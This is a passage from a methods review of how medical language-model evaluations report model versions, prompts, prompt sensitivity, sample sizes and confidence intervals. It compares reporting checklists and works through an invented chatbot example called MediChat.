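| Reasoning mode, in the abstract | 23 of 1,044 | 2.2% |
| All applicable settings, in the full text | 36 of 3,052 | 1.2% |

The figures for reasoning mode include only papers on models that had one. Medical papers gave dates more often than papers in some other fields (28%, compared with 5% in coding). An earlier audit of leading medical journals found a date in about half of papers. A missing date matters most when researchers used a model through a website. If they used an API and named a dated snapshot, readers can be fairly sure which model was tested.

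The audit also estimated that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models as a class instead of the models tested, and that the odds of this rose by about 23% a year. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a team that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without reasoning or web search, and concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". A doctor who reads only the abstract could reasonably think that the best models fail too. Some general conclusions have better support, for instance when a study tests many strong models, but the audit did not separate these from the rest.

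The 52.5% figure is corrected for errors by the DeepSeek model, which flagged about 42% of abstracts. Compared with labels based on two human coders, the model caught about 75% of the general conclusions and wrongly flagged about 5% of the other abstracts. If the true share is *x*, then 0.75*x* + 0.05(1 − *x*) = 0.42, which makes *x* about 53%. Gringras and Salahshoor use a more elaborate method but get nearly the same result. The human labels are uncertain too. Gringras and Salahshoor were the coders, and a language model settled their disagreements under Gringras's direction. The estimate is 50.2% using only one coder's labels and 58.6% using only the other's.

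Missing dates also made it hard for the audit to measure how far the tested models were behind the best ones available at the time. Gringras and Salahshoor used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score and sets GPT-5 at 150. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, a little less than the roughly 12 points between successive major generations of models. But where a paper gave no date, they generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points. The typical paper probably does test a model behind the best available, but the size of the gap is largely a guess.

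The audit also departed from its preregistered plan in three ways, all of which Gringras and Salahshoor disclose in the paper. They switched to the DeepSeek model because it was cheaper. They had planned to use only abstracts and added the full texts later, so the 18.4% and 21.2% are secondary results. When human coders judged which model a paper mainly tested, their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.68. The plan required Gringras and Salahshoor to stop and revise the method if kappa was below 0.80, but they carried on without doing so.

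These problems affect the estimated gap more than the disclosure rates, because finding a date is easier than deciding which model matters most. However, the human coders did not label dates or reasoning modes, so the error rate for those is unknown. The full texts also cover only about a quarter of the papers, with medicine and education overrepresented. The percentages could easily be off by several points, but reporting would still be poor even if the true rate for dates were twice as high.

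### VERSIO-AI

Gringras and Salahshoor propose their own checklist, VERSIO-AI, as a remedy. Version 1.2 has 13 items in four groups:

- *Model*: the exact version identifier, the provider and access method, and the dates of the evaluation
- *Tier and comparison*: why the researchers chose a larger or smaller model from the same family, what level of capability the paper makes claims about, and what they compared the model with
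- *Configuration*: reasoning mode, reasoning effort, tools, scaffolding (software that organises the model's work, for example as an agent) and prompting strategy
- *Evaluation and interpretation*: sampling settings and the number of runs, and whether the conclusion matches the evidence

The core items to report are the model's version, its level of capability and, for models that have one, the reasoning mode. Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject a paper without review if any of these is missing, and estimate that two sentences would usually cover them. To report capability, authors must say whether their claim is about the best models available, the models in common use or one particular tier. Authors who tested only gpt-5.4-mini, for example, could not present their result as evidence about the best models.

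A separate specification for VERSIO-AI has a different rule, under which journals would reject papers that lack the version or the date. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they have not reconciled the two rules. The version-and-date rule is better for studies of chatbot websites, which often hide the exact version, leaving the date as the best substitute. Editors can also check a date quickly, whereas judging whether a claim fits the model is better left to peer reviewers.

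### Whether existing guidelines already cover this

Gringras and Salahshoor justify a new checklist with two claims that are incorrect for medicine. The first is that none of the existing guidelines they list applies to the most common kind of evaluation, in which researchers test an off-the-shelf model on a practical task. The second is that the model's configuration is outside the scope of all these guidelines, including TRIPOD-LLM.

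One of TRIPOD-LLM's four research designs is the evaluation of an existing model. Gallifant and colleagues' example of this design is a study of biased diagnostic reasoning, the kind of evaluation Gringras and Salahshoor have in mind. Yet they describe TRIPOD-LLM as a guideline for clinical prediction models, a description that fits the original TRIPOD.

TRIPOD-LLM also covers four of the seven parts of the configuration that Gringras and Salahshoor name. It has items on the version, or snapshot (6a), the date for closed-source models (7c), the design of prompts (9a) and the sampling settings (6c), but not on the reasoning mode, tools or scaffolding.

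Their list of guidelines also leaves out CHART, and they mention MI-CLEAR-LLM only as the tool that an earlier audit used.

Gringras and Salahshoor are right about the remaining three parts, which are reasoning modes, tools and scaffolding. TRIPOD-LLM does not name them, and CHART and MI-CLEAR-LLM do little better. These settings have also changed the most since 2024, when the first models with a reasoning mode came out. VERSIO-AI may be more useful in law or education, where researchers have fewer guidelines to choose from. In medicine, adding an item on each of the three to CHART and MI-CLEAR-LLM would be simpler than asking authors to fill in another form. Gringras and Salahshoor would also prefer existing guidelines to absorb their items.

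### A configuration statement for the 50 questions

Suppose the chatbot in the running example is an invented product called MediChat, and the researchers used its website. Their report could include this statement:

> We tested MediChat (ExampleCorp) through its public website, using a free account, in Leeds, UK, on 9 and 10 November 2026. The website listed the model as "MediChat 3". ExampleCorp does not disclose the snapshot, the system prompt or the temperature, and users cannot change them. We left the reasoning mode on "automatic", the default. Web search was available, and the website showed that the model used it for 22 of the 50 questions. We turned off memory and custom instructions and started a new chat for each question. ExampleCorp announced no updates to the model between 1 and 15 November. Supplement 1 contains every prompt and answer, with the time of each.

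The statement includes what the researchers could not find out, so readers won't mistake a missing snapshot for carelessness. It also separates the tools available to the model from those it used. If most of the 15 unacceptable answers came from questions where the model did not search the web, the score might depend more on when MediChat searches than on its medical knowledge.

With an API, the researchers could be more exact:

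> We sent each question to medichat-3-2026-08-14 as a separate API request on 9 November 2026, with reasoning effort set to "high", a temperature of 1, no system prompt and no tools.

Another team could repeat this test for as long as ExampleCorp offers the snapshot. But the result would not show what patients get from the website, where the model has a system prompt and can search the web. The API is the better choice for finding out whether MediChat 3 is better than another model. Researchers who want to advise patients should test the website instead, even though nobody can repeat that test exactly.

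The abstract should make the same distinction. The study can support the claim that "in November 2026, the free version of MediChat 3 gave acceptable answers to 35 of 50 clinical questions", but not that "AI gives acceptable answers to 70% of clinical questions".

### How long the result stays useful

ExampleCorp may replace MediChat 3 before the paper comes out. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, the best available model's score on the Epoch index rose by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026, or roughly one major generation a year. At that pace, a team that tests the best model available and publishes six months later will be half a generation behind. Gringras and Salahshoor also cite Bin Tareaf and colleagues, who studied 11,628 records on language models in medicine and found a growing delay between the release of the newest model a study names and the study's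 publication.

A result from an older model may still hold for newer ones. Gringras and Salahshoor stress that their audit can't show whether a better model would change any paper's conclusion. They expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested models further behind the best, but found no clear difference. A newer model may still have some of the old one's faults, and may do worse at some things the old one did well.

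How long the 70% remains useful depends on who uses it. If a hospital has built its own software on a fixed snapshot, a test of that snapshot with the hospital's prompt and settings stays relevant until one of them changes. For patients on the website, the result could be out of date within weeks. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* handles this well by limiting its findings to the period when the researchers asked their questions and warning against treating them as permanent rankings of the models. Evidence of harm may stay relevant longer. If MediChat 3 recommended ibuprofen to a woman on warfarin, a regulator might still want to know how the company missed the problem, even after a newer model had replaced MediChat 3.

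A study's materials can remain useful after its score is out of date. If the researchers publish the questions, the rubric and all 50 answers, another team can put the same questions to a later model. *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* recommends publishing the prompts and answers, and STARD-AI has a related item (40b) on whether the outputs are stored and available for checking. The second team's graders should mark the old and new answers together, without knowing which are which. Otherwise, a rise from 35 acceptable answers to 42 might only mean that the new graders were more lenient.

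## Writing the prompt and testing other wordings

The report on MediChat includes every prompt, so another team could send the chatbot the same 50 questions. But patients will ask in their own words. One might write "Can I take ibuprofen for a sore knee while I'm on warfarin?" and another "im on warfarin n my knee hurts, can i take ibuprofen". If rewording a prompt without changing the task changes the model's score, researchers call this prompt sensitivity.

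Authors can disclose the prompt and how they developed it, and they can measure how much the score depends on the prompt's wording. Most of the newer checklists require both disclosures, but none clearly requires the measurement.

### What the checklists require

*Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (CHART) has the simplest requirements. Authors must print their prompts (5b) and describe how the prompts evolved, where they came from, who worked on them and whether patients helped (5a). No item mentions other wordings, and most authors would take the reproducibility item (9a) to mean sending the same prompt again.

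MI-CLEAR-LLM requires the exact text of representative prompts, ready to copy and paste, and a complete record if feasible. Authors must also explain why they chose particular words and say how many times they revised the prompts. Park and colleagues justify this with a radiology study in which a model classified liver scans using LI-RADS, a system for grading the risk of liver cancer. Changing "Determine the LI-RADS category" to "Calculate the LI-RADS category" produced substantially different output. Park and colleagues encourage authors to describe prompts that failed, but the checklist doesn't require a score for each version, so a reader may learn that a prompt went through six drafts but not how each one scored.

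TRIPOD-LLM requires researchers to report how they developed their prompts (9a, 9b), but is vague about whether they must test other wordings. Item 6c mentions "consistency of outputs" as part of prompt engineering. An author could read this as consistency across wordings, but could also satisfy it by running one prompt several times. This is surprising because Gallifant and colleagues themselves warn that differences in prompting can skew comparisons between models. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* followed TRIPOD-LLM and went beyond its requirements by making the comparison of prompt formats one of its aims.

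REFINE comes closest to requiring a test of prompt sensitivity. Under item 5.7, authors report how different prompting strategies and revisions affected performance. The item's examples include adding worked examples to the prompt, telling the model to reason step by step, and using another language. Researchers usually try these strategies to raise the score, whereas a sensitivity test uses wordings that should make no difference. Authors who tried only one prompt can also mark the item "not applicable".

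A generous reading of STARD-AI's item on variability in accuracy (item 21) could include variability between prompts, since the prompt is part of the index test. The developers probably didn't intend this, because the item comes from the 2015 version of STARD, and *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that labels each STARD-AI item as old, revised or new, does not list it as revised. Even on that reading, the item covers only the analyses that researchers chose to do, so a team that tested one wording has nothing to report.

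| | Prompt text | How researchers developed it | Effect of other wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Absent | Absent | Absent, unless 21 covers it |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Partly (6c, 9a, 9b) | Asked for (9a, 9b) | Absent, unless 6c covers it |
| CHART | Asked for (5b) | Asked for (5a) | Absent |
| MI-CLEAR-LLM | Asked for | Asked for | Absent |
| REFINE | Asked for (2.3) | Asked for (2.1) | Partly (5.7) |

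A reporting guideline can require researchers to say that they didn't do an experiment, even though it doesn't tell them which experiments to do. TRIPOD-LLM already does this for registration. Under item 14d, researchers who run an evaluation in a healthcare setting either give the registration number or state that they did not register the study. A similar item could read: "Give the score for every wording tested, or state that you tested only one."

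Many papers do not print the prompt. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviewed eight chatbot studies, of which five gave only parts of their prompts and three gave none.

### How much wording changes the score

Recent experiments on medical questions found that changing the prompt can have large effects, at least in small models. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested two sizes of MedGemma, Google's open medical model, on 4,183 multiple-choice questions and 1,000 questions about research papers, drawn from separate collections. Shuffling the answer options changed 59.1% of the predictions and lowered accuracy by up to 27.4 percentage points. Telling the model to reason step by step, which often helps general-purpose models, lowered accuracy by 5.7%.

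Sadanandan and Behzadan also ignored the models' written answers and took the option each model gave the highest probability. This gave 51.8% for the smaller model and 64.5% for the larger, better than any of the prompting strategies. A low score can therefore mean that the prompt drew out poorly what the model had learned. The shuffling result doesn't carry over directly to the MediChat study, because patients' questions have no answer options to shuffle.

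*Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026) tested models that read medical images, using several prompts about pneumonia. Gemma, a general-purpose model from Google, scored 56% on two of the prompts, but 41% and 15% on two versions of the question "Pneumonia present?"

Most of that drop seems to come from refusals, which rose from 1% on one of the better prompts to 45% and 84% on the two worse ones. If refusals counted as errors, Gemma got 41 right of the roughly 55 questions it answered per 100 on one of these prompts, and 15 right of the 16 it answered on the other. The wording apparently changed how often Gemma answered more than how well it read the images, although it may have answered only the easy cases. Authors should report refusals separately, since a refusal and a wrong diagnosis have different consequences for a patient.

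The same experiment shows that a stable score can still be a poor one. LLaVA, another general-purpose model, scored between 50% and 64% depending on the prompt, while its medical version, LLaVA-Med, scored 50% on every prompt. If half of the images showed pneumonia, a program that always answered "yes" would also score 50%.

Patients' questions can also suggest the answer they hope for. Wallace (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave models questions with a positive or negative framing, in technical or plain language. The models received the same expert-chosen documents each time, so differences between answers could not come from finding different evidence. Wallace tested whether each pair of answers pointed in the same direction about the treatment. Phrasing alone influenced the answers, and the effect of framing did not differ significantly between technical and plain language.

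*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) distinguishes leading questions from equivalent wordings. "Ibuprofen is fine with warfarin, isn't it?" suggests that the combination is safe, while "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" is neutral. A good chatbot should warn about bleeding in both cases, but it might reasonably begin its answer differently. Researchers should test both leading and equivalent wordings and report the results separately.

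It is hard to reword a prompt without changing its meaning. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, used software to replace medical terms with synonyms, such as "pyrexia" for "fever". Another of the paper's examples replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope", the instrument used for it. If the model's answer changes after a substitution like that, the new prompt may be at fault.

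Alkaeed's results are weak evidence for other reasons too. The experiment used 100 questions and old models such as GPT-3.5, and mainly measured how similar the answers were to a reference text and how many were valid. For GPT-3.5, the share of valid responses fell from 99.2% to 94.2% when the software changed the sentence structure. The paper's conclusion calls declines of this size a loss of accuracy, but a valid response can still be wrong.

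### Whether newer models are less sensitive

Researchers knew about the problem well before these studies. Sclar and colleagues published work on prompt formatting in 2024, and *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* cites two other early studies in which performance varied by up to 40% with formatting and up to 45% with equivalent wordings. These figures are maximums, and a typical difference would be smaller.

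Larger and more capable models seem to be less sensitive to changes in the prompt. Among the earlier studies Alkaeed reviews, one found that larger models were more robust to rewording. In another, distracting sentences lowered the performance of the small models LLaMA 2 and Mistral by 20% and 38%, but affected GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less. A third found that GPT-4 lost only about 2.8% when researchers reordered the answer choices. MedGemma lost up to 27.4 points in a similar test, though it came out about two years after GPT-4. The tests used different questions, but size and general ability probably matter more than release date.

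These experiments don't show how sensitive the best models of late 2026 are to wording. The experiments with the largest effects used small open models, and those that used the strongest models of their day are now old. MediChat 3 may not vary as much as MedGemma, but it may still vary. The researchers can find out by rewording their own questions.

### Five wordings of the same 50 questions

Suppose the researchers write each question in five styles, including the plain style they used originally. They do this before seeing any answers, and two doctors check that all five versions have the same meaning.

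| Style | Warfarin question | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | "Warfarin, sore knee, ibuprofen safe?" | 31 of 50 (62%) |
| Casual | "im on warfarin n my knee hurts, can i take ibuprofen" | 33 of 50 (66%) |
| Plain | "Can I take ibuprofen for a sore knee while I'm on warfarin?" | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Background first | "I take warfarin. My knee is sore. Can I take ibuprofen for it?" | 37 of 50 (74%) |
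| Formal | "Is ibuprofen safe for a sore knee during treatment with warfarin?" | 39 of 50 (78%) |

The scores for the five wordings have a mean of 70% and a standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the mean, of about 6.3 points. The scores differ from the mean by −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8 points. The squares of these differences add up to 160. Dividing by four, one less than the number of wordings, gives 40, and the square root of 40 is about 6.3. Some of this spread may be ordinary variation between runs of the same prompt, which researchers can separate out only by running each wording several times.

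A paper that reported only the formal style could truthfully say that MediChat gives acceptable answers to 78% of questions, and could satisfy CHART's item 5b by printing all 50 prompts. But readers would not know that the score was 16 points lower for patients who type in note form. They might also prefer MediChat to a rival that scored 74% in the plain style, where MediChat scored only 70%.

Two wordings can both score 70% overall but fail on different questions, so the researchers should also count how many questions changed grade. Suppose MediChat's answers were acceptable in all five styles for 27 of the 50 questions, in none for eight, and in only some for the other 15. MediChat would then be acceptable on 54% of the questions whatever the style, and on 84% if each question were asked in the style that worked best. The 54% matters more for safety, because patients can't know which style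 works best for their question.

The report could put all this in a few sentences:

> We wrote each question in five styles before running any prompts, and two doctors confirmed that the versions meant the same thing. The shares of acceptable answers were 62%, 66%, 70%, 74% and 78% (mean 70%, standard deviation 6.3 points). Of the 50 questions, 27 received an acceptable answer in every style and eight in none. Supplement 2 contains all 250 prompts and answers.

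This means five times as much grading, which is expensive if doctors do it. A team that can't afford it could reword a random sample of the questions and report how the results for those questions change.

### When one prompt is enough

A single score is appropriate when a product always uses the same prompt. For example, a hospital might buy software that summarises discharge letters using instructions that the company wrote and staff cannot change. Those instructions are part of the index test, just as the chemicals are part of a blood test, and a score for other instructions would not describe the product in use. The letters still vary, so the researchers need a varied sample of them.

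When users write their own prompts, the report should give the spread of results across different wordings. Many products combine a fixed system prompt with a question from the user. Researchers testing these products should vary only the wording of the question, which they can do even if the company keeps the system prompt secret.

The wordings should resemble what users type, and an average score should be weighted by how common each style is. The mean of 70% gives the five styles equal weight. If 60% of MediChat's users wrote in note form and 10% in each of the other styles, the expected score would be 0.6 × 62 + 0.1 × (66 + 70 + 74 + 78), or 66%. Researchers who don't know how patients write can collect real messages, with permission, or ask patients to phrase the questions themselves. CHART item 5aiii covers patients' involvement in writing prompts.

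Doctors' prompts vary as well. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* quotes the researcher Dietrich, who points out that a radiologist may unintentionally build an assumption into a query. Tests of a tool for radiologists therefore need to include such queries as well as neutral ones.

A wording that suits one model may not suit another, which makes models harder to compare. If each model answers the same five versions of the questions, readers can see whether the ranking depends on the wording. Researchers could instead look for the best prompt for each model, but they must then spend similar effort on each and not use the test questions in the search.

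### Tuning the prompt on the test questions

Researchers often improve a prompt by trying it out. They might find that MediChat gives vague answers, add "Name a safer alternative if there is one", and run the questions again. This is sensible if the final product will include that instruction. But if they use the same 50 questions to improve the prompt and to measure the final score, that score will tend to be too high.

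The example of the five wordings shows why. Suppose all five were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. On average, the highest of the five scores would still be about 7 points above the true score, and the highest of 20 would be about 12 points above it. In reality some wordings are better than others, so the formal style would probably score somewhere between 70% and 78% on new questions, but the original 50 questions aren't enough to tell where in that range.

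Tuning can also fit the prompt to particular questions. If MediChat fails the warfarin question and the researchers respond by adding "Always consider bleeding risk", its answer to that question will probably improve, but the instruction may not help with a question about asthma. Copying test questions into the prompt as worked examples is worse, because the prompt then contains the answers.

The remedy is a separate development set, a group of questions that researchers use only to write the prompt. They revise the prompt on these questions as often as they like, then stop changing it and run the test questions. Park and colleagues give an example from a study of liver MRI reports, in which three radiologists wrote 160 fictitious reports. The team used 20 of these to develop the prompt and 140 to test it, then tested it on 72 genuine reports by 17 radiologists. The genuine reports are the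 more demanding test because the same three radiologists wrote both the development reports and the fictitious test reports, so those two sets may share habits of phrasing.

Using separate questions to develop and test the prompt is not quite enough if the person who writes the prompt knows the test set. Someone who has read the warfarin question may add a line about bleeding to the prompt without running that question. Park and colleagues call this indirect leakage and recommend that authors state whether the people who developed the prompt were kept from seeing the test data.

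The checklists handle the tuning of prompts on test data better than they handle prompt sensitivity. MI-CLEAR-LLM requires authors to disclose any overlap between development and test data, and *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* requires them to confirm that they used no test data to optimise the prompt (item 4.10). A precise answer to TRIPOD-LLM's item 9b would also let readers notice an overlap. CHART requires authors to describe how the prompts evolved but does not require them to say which questions they tried the prompts on, so an author could describe ten rounds of revision on the test set without calling it a problem.

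For MediChat, the researchers could write 70 questions, assign 20 at random to development and keep 50 for the test. Twenty questions are too few to distinguish a prompt that scores 70% from one that scores 78%, but enough to reveal obvious faults, such as frequent refusals or answers that stop halfway. If the researchers change the prompt after seeing the test results and run the 50 questions again, those questions have become development questions too, and the researchers need new ones for the test. If they can't get new ones, they should report how many prompts they tried on the 50 questions and what each prompt scored.

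## Deciding how many questions to ask and how often to repeat them

After choosing their prompts, the researchers must decide how many questions to ask MediChat and how many times to ask each one. Asking more questions shows how the chatbot handles the range of things patients ask, while repeating a question shows how much its answers vary. Readers need to know about both to judge how far to trust the 70%.

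### The questions as a sample

Most readers want to know how MediChat would do on the next patient's question, not just on those 50. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions that the researchers could have asked. The score on the sample then estimates the average score in that population, as the 64 patients in the speed-bump study stood in for everyone with possible appendicitis.

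The assumption that questions are a random sample from a larger population doesn't fit every study. A medical school that wants to know whether a model passes this year's final exam is interested only in those questions, so the choice of questions adds no uncertainty. Researchers who write 50 questions themselves do want to generalise, but they haven't drawn the questions at random. They can still calculate a confidence interval, but it covers only the variation from random sampling and not the chance that they tend to write unusual questions, so the true uncertainty is larger than the interval suggests.

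### Sample size and precision in the checklists

Diagnostic researchers often calculate their sample size from the precision they want. The EQUATOR Network's *Intended sample size*, which explains STARD's item on the subject, gives the example of a study testing a scan for bowel growths. The researchers planned to recruit about 600 people. They expected 12% to have a growth of at least 6 mm and the scan to detect 80% of these, and they wanted to estimate that sensitivity to within about 8 percentage points. They needed so many people because only the 72 or so with a growth that size count towards sensitivity. Many diagnostic studies are much smaller. A survey of papers published in eight leading journals in 2002 found a median of 118 participants.

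*The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* requires authors to state the intended sample size and how they determined it (item 22) and to report the precision of their estimates, for example with 95% confidence intervals (item 31).

CHART has an item on how authors determined the sample size (item 8) but none on confidence intervals, although its developers recommend an interval in their explanation of item 10a. In the invented report that illustrates CHART, the reason given for wanting at least 60 responses is that an earlier study had found a difference between two models with 121. This satisfies item 8, which doesn't require authors to show that the number was large enough. The report then gives a result of 58 correct answers out of 60, with no interval.

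TRIPOD-LLM has no item on how many questions to ask or how often to repeat them. It requires sample sizes only for studies that use patient data (items 16b and 16d), and it mentions "statistical uncertainty" only as something to discuss among the limitations (item 19b). Its parent guideline is much stricter. The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist* (2024) requires authors to justify the study size as large enough to answer the research question (item 10) and to report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups (item 23a).

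| | Reason for sample size | Confidence interval | Differences between clusters, such as hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Asked for (22) | Asked for (31) | Absent, unless 21 covers it |
| TRIPOD+AI | Asked for (10) | Asked for (23a) | Asked for if examined (12d, 23b) |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| CHART | Asked for (8) | Absent | Absent |
| MI-CLEAR-LLM | Absent | Absent | Absent |

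Gallifant and colleagues' list of noteworthy changes to TRIPOD+AI doesn't include the removal of the items on sample size and confidence intervals. They may have dropped the sample size item because the usual calculations for prediction models don't apply to tasks such as translation or summarising. That wouldn't explain the missing confidence intervals, which are as easy to calculate for a chatbot as for a risk score. Authors who use TRIPOD-LLM should add both items.

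### An interval for 35 out of 50

The usual calculation starts with the standard error, which measures how far a score typically lies from the true value by chance. If a share *p* of *n* answers is acceptable, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 35 acceptable answers out of 50, it is √(0.7 × 0.3/50), or about 6.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, which in this example is from 57% to 83%.

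This method relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell curve. The approximation is poor when there are few questions or the score is close to 0% or 100%. If MediChat had given 49 acceptable answers out of 50, the interval would run from 94% to 102%.

The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every possible true score *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from *p*. For 35 out of 50, the condition is |0.7 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/50), which holds for *p* from 56% to 81%. For 49 out of 50, the interval runs from 89.5% to 99.6%.

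*Position* (2025), which advises against using the central limit theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, compared the methods by simulation. It generated 80,000 sets of results, each with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, from known true scores and checked how often each type of interval contained the true score. All the methods worked with many questions, but only the Wilson interval and Bayesian credible intervals were reliable with few. A Bayesian interval combines the data with a prior assumption about the score, and has a 95% probability of containing the true score if that assumption is right.

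Miller recommends the central limit theorem for tests with many questions, so the two papers disagree less than it seems. For MediChat's 70%, the choice of method moves each end of the interval by only one or two percentage points. But the Wilson interval is no harder to compute and also works for scores near 100%, so medical studies of this size should use it by default.

The same formula gives the number of questions needed for a given precision. For a margin of 5 points on either side of 70%, the researchers would need 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3/0.05², or about 323 questions. A margin of 10 points requires 81 questions, and a margin of 3 points requires 897. Halving the margin requires four times as many questions.

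Whether 50 questions are enough therefore depends on the claim. Suppose a hospital will offer patients a chatbot only if it answers at least 90% of questions acceptably. The interval of 56% to 81% is wide, but all of it is below 90%, so the hospital can reject MediChat without paying doctors to grade another 273 answers. However, 50 questions are too few to show whether MediChat is better than a chatbot that scored 75%.

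### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose the researchers also ask a rival chatbot their questions, and it gives 40 acceptable answers compared with MediChat's 35, a lead of 10 percentage points. To judge whether that lead could be due to chance, a reader needs to know how both chatbots did on each question.

| | Rival acceptable | Rival not acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediChat acceptable | 32 | 3 | 35 |
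| MediChat not acceptable | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Total | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The 39 questions on which both chatbots succeeded or both failed don't show which chatbot is better. Of the other 11, the rival alone succeeded on eight and MediChat alone on three. If the chatbots were equally good, each of these 11 questions would be like the toss of a fair coin, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would occur about 23% of the time (*p* = 0.23). This result is weak evidence that the rival is better, though it may well be.

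A paired comparison like this one is more sensitive than comparing the two totals. If the researchers treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the 95% interval for the 10-point difference would run from about −7 to 27 points. If they use the difference on each question, it runs from about −3 to 23. Miller explains that pairing helps whenever two models tend to do badly on the same questions, which he expects even of unrelated models. Pairing requires no additional data.

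In an invented example from Miller, a model called Dreadnought beats one called Galleon by about 3 points on each of two tests and loses a third by 2.5 points. The only statistically significant difference is Galleon's win, on a test with 5,000 questions. Dreadnought's two wins could be due to chance, so counting the tests each model won can mislead.

Miller also recommends doing a power analysis before the study to estimate how many questions are needed to detect a difference of a given size. If the true difference between the chatbots were 10 points and they differed on 22% of questions, as they did here, the researchers would need about 170 questions for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

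Comparing more models increases the risk of a false positive. Five chatbots make ten pairs, and if each comparison had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be about 40%. *evalci* (2026) presents a free program that corrects for this when comparing many models. It takes a table of per-question scores and also produces confidence intervals and paired tests.

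None of the checklists in the table above requires authors to report results for each question. CHART comes closest, because it requires authors to provide every answer, but readers can't rebuild the paired table unless the authors also publish the grade for each answer.

### Related questions

All of these calculations treat the questions as independent. Suppose instead that the researchers wrote ten patient stories and asked five questions about each. In one story, the woman on warfarin asks about ibuprofen, aspirin, a herbal remedy, alcohol and a missed dose. If MediChat lacks information about warfarin, it may fail all five, so the five answers are weaker evidence of its general ability than answers to five unrelated questions would be.

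Statisticians call such groups clusters. If *m* is the number of questions in each cluster and *r* is the correlation between scores in the same cluster, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With five questions per story and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3. The 50 questions then give about as much precision as 17 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 6.5 to 11.2 points.

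Miller measured how much clustering affects the standard error on three public tests, using Anthropic's models. DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and accounting for the clusters tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. MGSM has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and its standard error nearly doubled. On RACE-H, another reading test, the increase was only 10%. Miller concludes that the confidence intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models are probably too narrow on reading tests, because they ignore the clusters.

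Answers from several chatbots to the same question also form a cluster. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) describes an audit in which Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to five popular chatbots. Two experts rated the 250 answers and found 49.6% of them problematic. The margin of error would be about 6 percentage points if all 250 answers were independent, and about 14 points, the same as for 50 answers, if the chatbots always failed on the same questions. The actual margin is somewhere in between, and calculating it requires the results for each question.

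TRIPOD+AI has items on differences between clusters, but its examples are hospitals and countries, and TRIPOD-LLM dropped those items too. An author who follows any of the newer checklists could write five questions about each of ten patients and report a sample size of 50 without mentioning that the questions cover only ten patients.

### Questions that differ from what patients ask

Tiller and colleagues chose questions on topics prone to misinformation, such as vaccines, stem cells and cancer. That is a good way to look for weaknesses, but most people ask about other things most of the time, so the result doesn't mean that about half of all chatbot health answers are problematic.

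The mix of questions can change a score more than chance does. Suppose 30 of the MediChat questions are routine and 20 are about drug interactions. MediChat gives acceptable answers to 27 of the routine questions (90%) and 8 of the others (40%), or 35 of 50 overall (70%). If only 10% of real patients' questions concerned drug interactions, the expected score would be 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%, which is outside the interval of 56% to 81%. Adding more questions in the same proportions would only narrow the interval around 70%.

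The best remedy is to draw the questions at random from real messages, with permission. If that isn't possible, the researchers can report a score for each type of question, so that readers can reweight the scores for their own patients. A hospital pharmacy that mostly gets questions about interactions should expect a score closer to 40%.

STARD-AI has a useful item (28) on whether the data represent the distribution of the disease expected in the intended users. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be the distribution of topics, difficulty and writing styles in users' questions. CHART requires authors only to describe the sources of their prompts (5ai). Careful readers can infer a lot from the sources, but authors know their questions better and should make the comparison themselves.

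### Questions the model has already seen

Developers train language models on text from the internet, which may include the test questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination, or data leakage. A model that has seen the warfarin question with a sample answer may reproduce that answer but be unable to answer a similar question about another drug. The score then overstates how well the model would do on new questions. Repeating the questions more often or calculating a confidence interval will not reveal this.

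Outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial model's training data, so they can report only what makes contamination more or less likely. Park and colleagues require the most detail. Under MI-CLEAR-LLM, researchers who take questions from the internet should report the exact web addresses, whether the pages are open to everyone, and whether the model could have been trained on them. Park and colleagues add in their explanation that researchers should say whether copies may exist elsewhere online. They quote a study by Kim and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT on medical school radiology exams and argued that the questions were probably not in its training data because the public had no access to them.

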